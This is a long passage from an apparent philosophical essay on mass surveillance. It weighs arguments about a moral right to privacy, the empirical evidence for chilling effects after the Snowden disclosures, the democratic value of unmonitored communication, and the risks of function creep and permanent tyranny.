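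Bublitz also argued that anyone who accepts property rights should accept rights over one's own person, including a right to mental privacy. Persson and Savulescu agree that property rights presuppose rights over one's own body and mind. But they think he assumes that people can learn someone's thoughts only by invading her body, which a mind-reader who needed only a glance would not have to do.

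Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, challenges their claim about the passage of time. In his example, a gust of wind blows a woman's clothes away in public, and a passer-by sees her naked for a moment through no fault of his own. If he keeps looking, although she obviously hates it, he learns more about her body. Lundgren argues that even if privacy is a right that others not acquire certain beliefs, looking for longer can therefore violate it.

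Lundgren has two further reasons for thinking the man violates her right. A stare can make someone feel like an object even if she is not afraid of what the man will do next, and in this case Lundgren thinks the man's learning about her body itself harms her. He also argues that people who go out in public implicitly consent to being seen, but normally not to being stared at, though street performers are an exception.

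Persson and Savulescu later replied that the amount of information makes no difference. The passer-by might take in everything at a glance, and even if he learns more by staring, learning is not an act. They accept that continuing to look is an act and may violate the woman's rights, because he takes advantage of her and may humiliate her. The same long look could be permissible if he were checking whether she needed help.

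This reply makes their position consistent but concedes a good deal. The man has not touched the woman or her property, so if his stare violates one of her rights, it must be some other kind of right. A right against humiliation would not cover a case in which she was unconscious and never found out. A right against exploitation does not fit their claim that the stranger who spends the misdirected money violates no right. The obvious remaining candidate is a right that he not look at what she would want to keep him from seeing.

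### The omniscient God

Persson and Savulescu came to regard the thought experiment about God as nearly conclusive. Lundgren had replied in a footnote that an omniscient being cannot help knowing things about us. They countered that an omnipotent being could limit its own knowledge if goodness required it. In *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2025), Lundgren argued that God and a moral right to privacy do not conflict.

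The apparent conflict can also count against God rather than the right. *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy* (1984) derives the right to privacy from moral autonomy, which people have even against God, and concludes that an all-knowing God would violate it without justification. But a God who chose not to know people's secrets could not be the perfect and final judge. *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state* (Elliott and Soifer, 2017) tries to avoid the conflict by offering both an excuse and a justification for God's constant observation.

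Persson and Savulescu's argument fails if God could have a good justification for infringing a right to privacy. A morally perfect person might break into an empty cabin to save someone from freezing, even though the owner has a right to keep people out. Similarly, God could infringe a right to privacy and remain perfect, unless the right were absolute or God's reasons for looking were too weak. Even if God's knowledge wrongs nobody, monitoring by officials still might, because they lack God's motives and harmless ways of finding out.

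### What the argument would permit a state to do

Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, it does not follow that a state may intercept messages. The agency that copies the traffic on a cable, the engineers who store the copies and the analyst who opens an email are all acting. Only learning what is in the email is something that happens to the analyst. Whether the earlier actions wrong the sender depends on which ways of finding out are wrong.

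If monitoring wrongs people only when it trespasses on their bodies or property, the results are odd. Bostrom's freedom tags would need a strong justification, because the state would be forcing people to wear something around their necks. Copying email would need much less, since the sender usually owns neither the cable nor the server, and the company that does own them may have agreed to the copying. A sensor that could see through walls from across the street might need no justification, provided that nobody misused what it revealed, so a state could avoid wronging people just by buying better sensors.

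Persson and Savulescu could still support a law against such sensors, for the same reason that they support laws against stalking. But a legal right that rests on the common good is secure only while the government believes it serves that good. If a government came to believe that reading everyone's messages would prevent a massacre, it would have the same kind of reason to repeal the law as it had to pass it.

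### Thomson's reduction to other rights

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* (1975) reached a conclusion that sounds similar but protects people much better from such sensors. She began by remarking that nobody seems to have a very clear idea what this right is. One familiar proposal is that it is a right "to be let alone", but police who watched Smith through the walls of his house with an X-ray device and listened to him with an amplifier could claim to have let him alone.

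Thomson proposed that every right we think of as a privacy right is already part of some other right, such as people's rights over their own persons and property. For example, a man who keeps a pornographic picture in a wall safe has a right that others not look at it, because he owns it. If he carelessly leaves it where anyone can see it, others don't wrong him by looking. On this view, people have privacy rights because they have these other rights, and "privacy" is only a name for a collection of them.

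Persson and Savulescu think that someone who looks through a wall violates no property right, because looking does nothing to the house. Thomson thinks that owning something includes a right that others not look at it. She wrote that a neighbour who invents an X-ray device does not violate her right to privacy by owning the device, but does when he trains it on the wall of her house.

Thomson accepted that gossip might refute her proposal, in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Thomson on privacy*. Suppose that some acquaintances exchange very personal facts about someone, all learned without violating any right or breaking any confidence. If their gossip violates a right, it does not seem to be a right over that individual's person or property. Thomson decided that it violates none. One question in the notes is why she did not appeal to a right against distress. Perhaps it is because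 she denied elsewhere that distress shows a violation when it depends on the sufferer's beliefs, a view Persson and Savulescu share. For example, a man may feel intolerably insulted when people don't constantly compliment him, but he has no right to their compliments.

A government agency could be in the same position as the gossips if it bought facts about someone from many companies, each of which had obtained them properly, and combined them into a profile that revealed an illness or a love affair. On Thomson's view, this might not violate any right, even if the person was anxious about what the agency knew.

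Thomas Scanlon, replying to Thomson in 1975, proposed that privacy rules share a purpose. According to *Scanlon on privacy*, another set of lecture notes, he thought that convention marks out zones where people can move about without worrying about observers. This would explain why a guest can object to a microphone in a bedroom she does not own. Because convention sets the boundaries, people might stop treating messages as a private zone if everyone grew up with monitored messages, though they would presumably still need a private zone somewhere.

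### The diary in the coffee shop

Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, argues that people lose privacy only when someone reads their information. In his example, a stranger finds a diary in a coffee shop and returns it to its owner unopened. He compares this case with three variations. In the first, she reads the diary but never uses what she learns. In the second, she reads it and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. In the third, she hasn't read it, but she guesses from the owner's face that it contains something scandalous, pretends to have read it and demands the money.

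Macnish imagines different cases in which a stranger gets hold of someone's diary. He argues that the owner loses privacy only if the stranger reads it. But he thinks the owner is worse off facing blackmail over an unread diary than if the stranger had read it and kept quiet. He concludes that losing control of information is different from losing privacy and can be more harmful.

He explains part of the harm using the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's analysis of risk. While the owner has her diary, she decides whether to reveal its contents, and she gains or loses by the decision. Once a stranger has it, he can decide to sell the story and keep the money, while the owner's reputation suffers. People tend to take more risks when the harm would fall on someone else. Officials who hold unread emails are in the stranger's position, and citizens who can't tell whether anyone has read theirs have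 reason to behave as if someone had.

Many philosophers instead define privacy as control, which most naturally means an effective choice about who learns what. A person loses that choice as soon as an agency copies her email.

*Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?* (Menges 2020) defends a different kind of control, drawn from the debate about free will. In a well-known type of example, a neurosurgeon has put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Obama if he shows any inclination to vote for someone else. Jones decides on his own to vote for Obama, and the chip never activates. He could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible for his vote.

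Menges describes a similar case with the diary. The stranger has decided to read the last entry by three o'clock and is too strong for the owner to stop. At five to three the owner comes back, says she is worried about her memory, and asks the stranger to look at what she wrote that morning. She could not have kept the entry secret, but the stranger reads it because she asked. Menges calls this *source control*, meaning that any information about a person that reaches others does so through her in the right way, for instance by her free and informed consent. He thinks privacy consists in this kind of control, not in having a choice.

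An agency can store someone's data without taking away her source control. Suppose the data show that Anna emailed her psychotherapist at noon on Friday. Menges writes that until an official looks at the data, Anna can still be the one who tells the agency about the email. He therefore agrees with Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time of Snowden's disclosures, that collecting data without reading it did not take away anyone's privacy.

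In a later paper, *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) gives a further reason for not defining the right as a right to choose. Someone emails friends in a distant country that she is in love, but her housemate has hacked the email service so that nobody can decipher the message. The housemate has taken away her choice about whether her friends find out, but nobody has learned anything about her, and Menges thinks the housemate has wronged her without infringing her right to privacy. On Menges's own account, others should not seek out or pass on information about a person unless doing so expresses, and does not conflict with, her lasting desires for things she wants for their own sake.

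He thinks the housemate example is also a problem for a narrower right to decide whether information stays concealed. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt defend a similar right in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End* (2022). They accept that other critics have found genuine counterexamples to their definition of "Negative Control", but deny that they must therefore abandon the idea.

The accounts have different implications for a message that an agency copies without the sender's agreement:

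| Account of privacy | The agency stores the message unread | A program searches it | An official reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Macnish) | No loss | Disputed | Loss |
| Control as effective choice | Loss | Already lost | Already lost |
| Source control (Menges) | No loss | No loss, unless the program counts as another party | Loss |

Macnish assumed in 2018 that access meant access by a human, and left open whether an automated keyword search also counts. If it does, he wrote, the agencies violated privacy on a huge scale even on his own account. The same uncertainty affects Persson and Savulescu's definition. If a program has no beliefs, an agency could use one to search everyone's messages without violating even the right whose existence they deny.

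Macnish and Menges both think that bulk collection can be wrong even if it takes away nobody's privacy. Macnish worries about the risk it creates, and thinks that complaining about privacy makes it too easy for the agencies to answer that they read only a few messages, a reply that does nothing to reduce the risk to everyone else. Menges adds that people need protection from the power of others, and that an agency can gain power over them by having machines analyse their data.

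### What is left of the right

An absolute right has little support in this debate. Menges accepts that strangers might be justified in reading his emails if that were the only way to prevent doomsday. Lundgren thinks the duty to look away from a naked woman can be overridden when a driver needs to watch the road or when the woman needs help. Someone who rejects Persson and Savulescu's argument can therefore still agree with them that officials may read private messages to prevent a catastrophe.

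The most defensible right is a right that others not try to find out what a person keeps to herself, though strong enough reasons can outweigh it. The objection that learning is not an act does not defeat this right, because trying to find something out is an act. The right also explains why it is wrong to stare at an unconscious woman even if she will never know. It gives people less protection against the storage of messages that nobody reads. The main objection to such storage is the power and risk it creates, and Persson and Savulescu could accept that objection too.

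The right makes more difference once an official starts reading. Suppose an official looking for someone like the microbiologist reads the emails of a man who has nothing to do with her. The official finds nothing, deletes the emails and forgets them, and the man never knows. If the only moral reasons against monitoring concern trespass and misuse, he has no complaint, even if the official had no need to read his emails. If he has a right not to be monitored, the danger may have justified reading them, but not if the official could have found her just as well without doing so.

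## The argument that free thought and democracy need unmonitored communication

The main arguments for leaving communication unmonitored concern how people change their behaviour when they know they might be monitored. The man whose emails the official read and forgot never learned what had happened, but in a country that monitored everyone, people would know that it might happen to them at any time, and some would write different emails. These arguments apply even if the officials are honest, delete what they don't need and want only to prevent mass death, and they don't depend on whether anyone has a moral right to privacy.

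### Forming ideas

The American law professor Neil Richards coined the phrase "intellectual privacy" for protection from surveillance or interference while people are generating ideas. He intends this protection for anyone with an intellect, not just intellectuals, according to Fordham Law School's *Author Neil Richards discusses ‘intellectual privacy’*.

Richards's article *Intellectual Privacy* starts with freedom of thought and extends to private spaces, the right to read and confidential communication. People do much of their thinking by reading, they need a private place to do it, and they try out half-formed ideas on friends before defending them in public. Richards argues that all the traditional reasons for protecting free speech depend on people being able to develop ideas in this way first, because the legal right to say anything is less valuable to people who have never dared to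 explore an unusual idea.

A student might spend a month half persuaded that democracy is a mistake. She reads fascist writers, argues their case in emails to a friend, and then gives the idea up. A record of that month would look like a fascist's, and even a well-meaning official might misread it. If she expects this, she may read something safer instead. Richards thinks surveillance makes people act "more normal", and the pressure falls mainly on ideas that society does not yet accept, since people don't need courage to look up popular ones. Most unpopular ideas are probably wrong, but people have to examine them to find out which ones are.

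This argument depends on what people believe about monitoring. Even a false rumour of a programme might inhibit many people, but a perfectly secret programme would inhibit nobody. The political philosopher Annabelle Lever (2015), in *Democracy, Privacy and Security*, points out that secret surveillance still leaves people open to misinterpretation and to the misuse of state power. Citizens also cannot debate or vote on a programme they have never heard of.

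A state could instead announce exactly what its officials look for. That would reassure readers of political philosophy more than readers of microbiology, because someone learning how a virus spreads between people would, for a while, resemble the person the state was trying to find.

### Close relationships

In *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), the philosopher James Rachels argued that people need some control over who knows what about them to have different kinds of relationships. A woman tells her husband things she would not tell her employer, and two friends know they are close partly because of what they tell each other. If everyone could hear everything, nobody could confide only in a spouse or a friend.

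Lever adds that people often want privacy for someone else's sake. They need it to keep other people's secrets, and they may hide their own troubles to avoid burdening a friend. Monitoring therefore exposes people who haven't sent any messages themselves. If a man emails his sister about a colleague's miscarriage, an official who reads the email learns about it too, though the colleague may have trusted the man to tell nobody.

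But a distant official is a stranger to the people being monitored. Couples talk in front of nurses and taxi drivers, and many people would mind much less if a stranger read their letters than if a neighbour did. The argument from relationships is therefore strongest against informers and local police, who may know the people they watch, and weaker against software that discards nearly everything, provided that people believe it does.

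### Conferring, organising and leaking

Lever's main argument is political. In a democracy, she writes, citizens have an equal claim to take part in government, not just to be consulted or have their interests looked after. They compete for power, and the losers must be able to try again. Lever thinks anonymity and confidentiality limit this competition in ways that help people with incompatible beliefs treat one another as equals.

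The secret ballot is the most familiar example. John Stuart Mill thought people should normally vote in public because they owed their fellow citizens an account of their choice. In *Privacy and Democracy*, Lever (2012) draws on the reasons for rejecting his view and argues that privacy is part of what makes a government democratic, as well as a means to democracy.

Governments rely on confidentiality too. Ministers discuss policy in private so that they can speak frankly, and Lever accepts this as one reason for cabinet secrecy. If citizens have an equal claim to govern, it is hard to see why ministers should have this protection while people planning a campaign against them should not. A government that could read the opposition's strategy would have an unfair advantage even if it tried to ignore what it learned. An employee who wants to tell a journalist about an official mistake also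 needs to keep her identity from the government.

Lever discusses *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the US Supreme Court protected the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Alabama had demanded the list under a law meant to make business associations answer for any harm they caused. On Lever's reading, the Court accepted that the state needed some way to hold organisations to account, but thought the names of the leaders were enough. Alabama wanted to obstruct the civil rights movement, but Lever thinks this motive was irrelevant to what powers the state could claim, so an honest government would have had no right to the list either.

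Lever uses the case to criticise David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, whose guidelines for surveillance include good motives, proportionate methods and the absence of a reasonable alternative. She objects that such guidelines help a state decide when to use a surveillance power, but not which powers it should have. She also rejects his assumption that privacy must give way to security whenever the state cannot protect both, because some people need privacy to be secure. In Alabama in the 1950s, a Black family could lose their jobs or their home if neighbours learned of their NAACP membership.

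A public organisation can keep its members anonymous and still be held to account through its named leaders, but a microbiologist working alone has no organisation to hold to account. People planning an attack want secrecy for some of the same practical reasons as workers planning a strike. Lever's argument shows why the strikers should have secrecy, but it includes no way to protect theirs without also protecting the attackers'.

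### Social progress

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Jon Penney, a legal scholar, apply a similar argument to changes in morality. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (July 2026), they predict systems that would track everything people do in public and much of what they do in private. Such a system would detect someone littering or jaywalking, add the offence to their official record and fine them immediately. Computers could already log where people went and whom they contacted. Schneier and Penney think the important change is that AI can also analyse what people say, which used to require human analysts.

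They are most concerned about the *chilling effect*, in which people refrain from lawful speech, reading or association because they may be watched. Drawing on Penney's book, they name four things that strengthen it: surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority. A system that combines all four has a stronger chilling effect than one that uses surveillance alone.

One of their examples is Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at a major intersection. A large electronic billboard then showed his face, name and identity number, with an official message that he was untrustworthy. Anyone who saw it might have wondered what else could put a person on the billboard.

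Schneier and Penney argue that this kind of pressure would hold back moral change. In their account, same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were at first illegal and considered immoral, then considered moral but still illegal, and finally considered moral and made legal. Opinion changed because a counterculture experimented with forbidden ways of living and eventually persuaded other people that morality could change. If surveillance deters such experiments, they write, "social progress becomes impossible".

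That conclusion is too strong. Campaigners can also argue openly for a change in the law, and once a few American states had legalised marijuana, voters elsewhere could look at the results. But the first states to legalise it would have had much less evidence if nobody had ever smoked it illegally.

The argument is partly a defence of imperfect law enforcement, since the people in these examples did more than speak and read; they also broke the law, and most of them got away with it. It is therefore less relevant to a system that intervenes only against preparations for mass killing. But a state that followed Bostrom's suggestion of practising on ordinary crime would build a system close to the one Schneier and Penney fear.

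### Evidence for chilling effects

Chilling effects are hard to measure because researchers have to find out what people would have said or read if nobody had been watching. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of the idea, admitted in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance partly because it found the plaintiffs' fears too speculative. Snowden's disclosures four months later gave researchers a natural experiment in which they could compare people's behaviour before and after the news.

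*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics. The articles matched keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "nuclear enrichment". They received more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. The monthly average fell 19 per cent, from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

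People might have been using Wikipedia less overall, so Penney also ran a regression that controlled for total traffic to the site and separated a sudden drop from a change in the long-term trend. He repeated the analysis for different groups of articles, including a comparison group about security agencies that he expected to worry readers less.

| Articles | Immediate change in monthly views | Trend after June 2013 |
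|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Down 853,586 (almost 30%) | Still rising slightly |
| The same without "Hamas" | Down 540,318 (just under 20%) | Falling by about 33,000 a month, after rising by about 30,000 |
| 31 that raised the most privacy concerns | Down 262,075 (over 25%) | Falling, after rising |
| 25 on security agencies | Down 1,099 (not statistically significant) | No significant change |

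The immediate drop appears in every version of the terrorism results, but the lasting decline disappears if the analysis includes the article on Hamas. That article usually had about 72,000 views a month, but 1.2 million in July 2014, during a war in Gaza. Penney suggests that people may have wanted to follow the war more than they feared surveillance. Alternatively, the war may have brought in enough new readers to hide a decline among the regular ones.

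Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, so this is fairly direct evidence that lawful reading fell. Penney found no sign that anyone had been prosecuted for it, so he thinks readers feared something vaguer, such as being labelled deviant by the authorities. But his data measure page views, not individual readers, and cannot show why anyone stayed away. Bombs had killed three people at the Boston Marathon two months before the disclosures, so interest in terrorism may already have been falling from a peak. The comparison with other articles only partly rules this out, because the bombing may have drawn fewer readers to those articles than to the ones on terrorism.

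Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average was 2.62. He treats this as support for a chilling effect, though it is below the midpoint and suggests that many people would keep reading.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) had already used Google data to study 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters scored the terms for sensitivity. The results suggested that people became less likely to use search terms that might get them into trouble with the US government, though the effect varied by country. Penney reports a fall in average Wikipedia views that was larger than the differences in their study. The Google study covers more countries, but Google Trends is less detailed than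 Wikipedia's counts of actual views.

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found much less reaction among American web users between May 2013 and January 2014. In the week after the first reports, the share of users of Microsoft's search engine who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. By comparison, the birth of Prince George that July raised searches about him by 1.5 points in a day. Use of Tor, which hides what people do online, rose by up to 10 per cent, but only from the third to the fifth week. Interest in privacy soon fell to its earlier level or below, although the press kept covering the story.

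These results don't contradict Penney's, because the study measured interest in privacy, not whether people avoided sensitive subjects. Someone can skip an article on dirty bombs without caring enough about privacy to install Tor. Still, the quick loss of interest makes a large and permanent chill less likely.

When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans who had heard of the programmes, 17 per cent said they had changed how they used search engines at least somewhat, and 18 per cent said the same about email. In each case, more than four in five did not report such a change. Some respondents may have misremembered, or claimed a change as a protest.

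Speaking exposes people more than reading does. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff studied the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they hold a minority opinion keep it to themselves. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, she showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq. Most participants supported or tolerated surveillance. When they were thinking about government monitoring, they were more willing to speak if they thought the majority agreed with them and less willing if they thought it did not.

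The experiment measured what people said they would do about an invented post, so it cannot show whether they would actually have kept quiet or how long the effect lasts. But if the result holds, public support for monitoring does not mean that monitoring has no effect on speech, because its supporters conformed most.

The studies of web traffic measure how people reacted to news about surveillance. The NSA was already collecting data in bulk before June 2013, but most people read about dirty bombs without worrying about being monitored. People might get used to open monitoring, just as they lost interest in the news. Or the effect might be much larger under a system like Bostrom's freedom tags, which would be impossible to forget and could lead to a visit from an officer. These studies can't show which is more likely, because nobody in them lived under such a system.

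### Whether democracy needs much privacy

The philosopher Firmin DeBrabander argued in *Life after Privacy* (2020) that democracy can survive with little privacy. He points out that people have rarely had much of it and now willingly give it up for convenient technology. In his view, democracy depends far more on a lively public realm, where citizens meet and act together, than on privacy.

The American civil rights movement gives some support to the view that political movements can succeed under surveillance. The FBI tapped Martin Luther King's telephone, but the movement still won major victories, largely through public marches and boycotts. The NAACP nevertheless went to the Supreme Court to keep its members' names secret, so its leaders evidently did not think public action was enough. Successful movements are also a biased sample, because a campaign that surveillance stopped early would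 leave few records for historians.

Many critics of modern surveillance compare it to the panopticon, a prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing when. William Simon, a law professor, criticised this comparison in his essay *Rethinking Privacy* (2014) and thinks these critics exaggerate the danger. He also thinks broad surveillance can be fairer than surveillance of suspects, because the police may choose suspects out of prejudice. Lever partly agrees on fairness, since she finds racial profiling much harder to justify than searching everyone or searching people at random.

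Bentham's panopticon fits the programmes that Snowden revealed rather poorly. Its prisoners knew about the guard and expected him to punish them, whereas most people whose data the NSA collected never noticed any consequence. That may be why their interest in the subject faded so fast. The panopticon fits Schneier and Penney's prediction much better, because the system they imagine would tell people about each offence and fine them immediately.

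Simon's point about fairness is a good reason to monitor everyone rather than only a disliked minority, but a weaker reason to monitor everyone rather than hardly anyone. Universal monitoring may also affect people unequally, since people with conventional opinions have less to hide than dissidents do.

### Whether the value gives way as the threat grows

Lever denies that privacy is obviously less important than self-preservation, whether of individuals or of a whole society. She observes that people sometimes risk their lives to protect a confidence, and that others may admire them for it. But she discusses terrorism by groups like the IRA, which never threatened to kill a billion people. Risking one's own life for a friend's secret also differs from risking the lives of strangers who have not agreed to it.

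The value of unmonitored communication must give way to some extent when the threat is large enough. People killed in a catastrophe can no longer think freely or organise, and the survivors might soon lose their freedoms, as in Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons. Valuing free thought and democracy is therefore itself a reason to want such a catastrophe prevented.

However, monitoring everyone does disproportionately more harm to democratic life than monitoring a few suspects. If police tap the phones of a hundred suspects, almost everyone else can still read, confide and plan as before, and a dissident can still find someone to talk to in private, which she could not do if the state monitored everyone. A worsening threat could therefore justify a large increase in targeted surveillance, with fairly little harm to democratic life, well before it justified monitoring the whole population.

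How long a threat lasts matters as well as how large it is. Governments have censored letters in wartime and stopped when the war ended. But knowledge of how to make a weapon is hard to erase, so monitoring that began because of a new pathogen might have to continue until someone found a reliable defence against it, perhaps for generations. Schneier and Penney's argument matters more over such a long period, because the moral changes they describe took decades. People who had never known unmonitored conversation might also find it hard to judge what they were missing.

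## The argument that surveillance powers are themselves a danger to democracy

Surveillance may harm free thought even if every official is honest. Another objection is that some current or future officials may be dishonest. People who raise it worry less about being watched than about the power that surveillance gives officials.

### A surveillance state that nobody could misuse

Königs tests this objection by imagining a stable democracy where large-scale surveillance poses no such danger. No employee looks at the data without authority, and none of it leaks. The government uses it only to enforce laws justly, and checks and balances guarantee that later governments will do the same. Königs admits that even this state makes him uneasy, but he thinks it would be irrational to object to it, because it would make people safer with no obvious downside. He suspects that the unease comes from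 experience with real surveillance systems, none of which has had these features.

Königs concludes that collecting data is not a separate wrong. Losing control privacy matters because someone may then read or misuse the data. But he thinks an official who reads someone's email harms her even if the official is perfectly virtuous and cannot tell anyone else. He concedes that this view rests mostly on intuition, though he points out that people often feel exposed or humiliated when a stranger learns something intimate about them.

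Real states fall well short of the imaginary one. Königs mentions reports that employees of the US National Security Agency used its tools to spy on their partners, and a breach of a government database that exposed the data of 50 million Turks. Still, he doesn't think unauthorised reading explains why mass surveillance horrifies people, since modern agencies open so little of what they collect. He finds the fear of what governments will do with the data more compelling.

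### Enforcing laws that a state has no right to enforce

A government has *political legitimacy* if it has a moral right to make laws and enforce them. It needs this right because every law rests on force. If someone ignores a fine and then ignores the court, police will eventually take her to prison. Surveillance helps the state enforce its laws, so Königs argues that surveillance is objectionable whenever the law it helps enforce is illegitimate. He gives three reasons why even people who accept democratic government should worry about this.

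Democracies can decay, and a government that no longer answered to voters would inherit the cameras and archives of the one before it. Königs adds that these might also help such a government take power, because it would already know who its opponents were. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* raises this worry as an objection to Bostrom's proposal. "Turnkey totalitarianism" describes a surveillance system so complete that a tyrant has only to turn the key. Archives are worse than cameras in one respect, because a citizen can be more careful about what she writes after a bad election but cannot take back the emails she sent in the ten years before it.

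Königs also worries that more surveillance would put more people in prison under illegitimate laws. The philosopher David Estlund argues that if a democracy voted to boil offenders in oil, the law would be illegitimate however fair the vote. Königs thinks that prison, with its isolation and risk of assault, is cruel enough to make some laws against nonviolent crime illegitimate too. He quotes Snowden's remark that the "total automated enforcement" of laws on pets or home businesses would be intolerable.

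A defender of surveillance could answer that the problem is the severity of the penalties. If the police caught nearly every offender, a legislature could make them much lighter and might still deter as many people. The worry also hardly applies to someone preparing to kill millions, and Königs himself thinks terrorists belong in prison. The worry becomes serious if the system built to find terrorists is then used against drug users.

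Königs also worries that existing democracies don't meet the standards philosophers have set for them. John Rawls thought that officials exercise power properly only if they sincerely believe they could justify it by reasons other citizens might reasonably accept. Seyla Benhabib requires free and unconstrained public deliberation. Königs doubts that most lawmaking comes close to either ideal. Surveillance programmes may do especially badly, because governments often adopt them in secret.

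Taken literally, this argument would cast doubt on almost every law in every democracy, including the laws against murder. Königs acknowledges this and accepts that if any laws are legitimate, those against terrorism and serious crime are. The remaining objection is to how governments set up surveillance, and a parliament could answer much of it by debating a programme openly before creating it.

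### The republican reply

Königs thinks how wrong it is to collect information depends on the risk of what may come later. Republicans, who in political philosophy are people who understand freedom as the absence of domination, think this leaves something out. Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of republicanism, uses the standard example of a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes and perhaps never will, but Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave could not stop him.

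On this account, officials dominate the whole population if they can read anyone's messages and use what they find without anyone being able to stop them, even before they read any. A good record doesn't refute this, because it shows only that officials have behaved well so far, which can also be true of a slave's master.

Königs's imaginary state does not refute this argument, because he gives it both a virtuous government and unbreakable checks. If it had only the virtuous government, the chance of misuse might still be zero, since these particular officials would never consider it. Königs would then have no grounds to object to the collection, but a republican would, because citizens would be depending on the officials' characters. If citizens could instead inspect the system, dismiss the people running it and shut it down, republicans could accept that state too, so their objection is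 to uncontrolled surveillance.

They then have to say how much control is enough. Few republicans want to abolish armies or police forces, though these could also do terrible things to people. Pettit holds that a state is legitimate only to the extent that it gives each citizen an equal share in controlling the government, and he concedes that almost no democracy does this.

The argument can also support surveillance. A microbiologist who could release a deadly virus whenever she chose would have unchecked power over millions of people, who would depend on her goodwill as a slave depends on his master's. A republican therefore has a reason to want someone to watch her, but will also want to know who can dismiss the watchers and whether anyone would find out if they started watching other people.

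### How surveillance spreads to other uses

At almost any given time, a system for preventing rare catastrophes has no catastrophe to prevent. Its staff and equipment are already in place, so letting another agency search the data costs very little. The first such request will probably be for a good purpose, such as finding a kidnapped child, and a politician who opposes it will seem to care more about procedure than about the child. Agencies can then cite it as a precedent for the next request. Bostrom's proposal would speed up this expansion, since the operators would need to practise on ordinary crime.

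Function creep of this kind does not require bad motives. American states photograph drivers to issue licences. Königs describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement used facial recognition to search millions of those photographs, possibly to find undocumented immigrants, without seeking approval from the drivers, the states or a court. He also cites the Hemisphere Project, which gave the Drug Enforcement Administration access to a vast database of telephone records from AT&T. This is weaker evidence of function creep, because the project was aimed at drug crime and did not begin as a defence against terrorism, but it does show a democracy running a very large programme that the public learned about only by accident.

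The FBI's counterintelligence programme, COINTELPRO, is a better-documented case of abuse. It began in 1956 as an effort to disrupt the American Communist Party, when the Soviet Union had spies in the United States and a growing nuclear arsenal. Over the next fifteen years the FBI extended its methods to the Ku Klux Klan, Black political organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. The FBI's official reason for tapping Martin Luther King's telephone in 1963 was that it suspected one of his advisers of ties to the Communist Party. Agents later hid microphones in his hotel rooms. In 1964 the bureau sent him recordings with an anonymous letter, which he took as an attempt to make him kill himself.

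The FBI had gone looking for a Soviet conspiracy, but by then it was using evidence of King's affairs to try to destroy him. Most of the programme targeted particular people, and the attorney general had approved the telephone taps on King. Restricting surveillance to named suspects therefore does not remove the danger, though it limits how many people an agency can treat this way at once.

The public found out about the programme because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971, stole its files and sent copies to newspapers. The bureau closed the programme within weeks, and a Senate committee later investigated it in detail. American democracy exposed the abuse and survived it, which is some comfort, but the exposure depended on the burglars being able to plan in private for several months. Under anything like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, the police would have stopped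 them before the break-in.

### Permanent tyranny as a catastrophe

The United States recovered from COINTELPRO, but the economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether a tyranny could arise that nobody would recover from. He wrote about this for Bostrom and Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and published extracts on the economics site Econlib (2005) while working on it.

Caplan begins by noting that the worst totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarian states always soften or collapse like this, which would make them terrible but temporary, or whether these cases were luck.

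Caplan thinks the weak point of a totalitarian regime is succession. The regime lasts only if the next generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the founders did. It could try to keep future leaders away from foreign ideas, but then it would fall behind its rivals. If it lets them learn from freer countries, some will stop believing in the regime. This dilemma exists only because there are freer countries. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and that the main technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem.

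In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave, as a guess, a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. That is about one in 20,000 per year if the annual risk of one emerging is constant. But the estimate covers every kind of future, including those in which nobody builds a worldwide monitoring system. By Caplan's reasoning, the probability should be higher in a world with a single government that monitors everyone.

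Surveillance would give a regime part of what it needs to last. If it could read the private messages of every rising official, it could remove doubters early. But that might not be enough. Mao did not lack information about Deng, whom he twice removed from office for disloyalty. Deng came back because other leaders needed him and Mao eventually died. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, stresses that a regime would also have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change. 80,000 Hours only sometimes recommends working on this risk.

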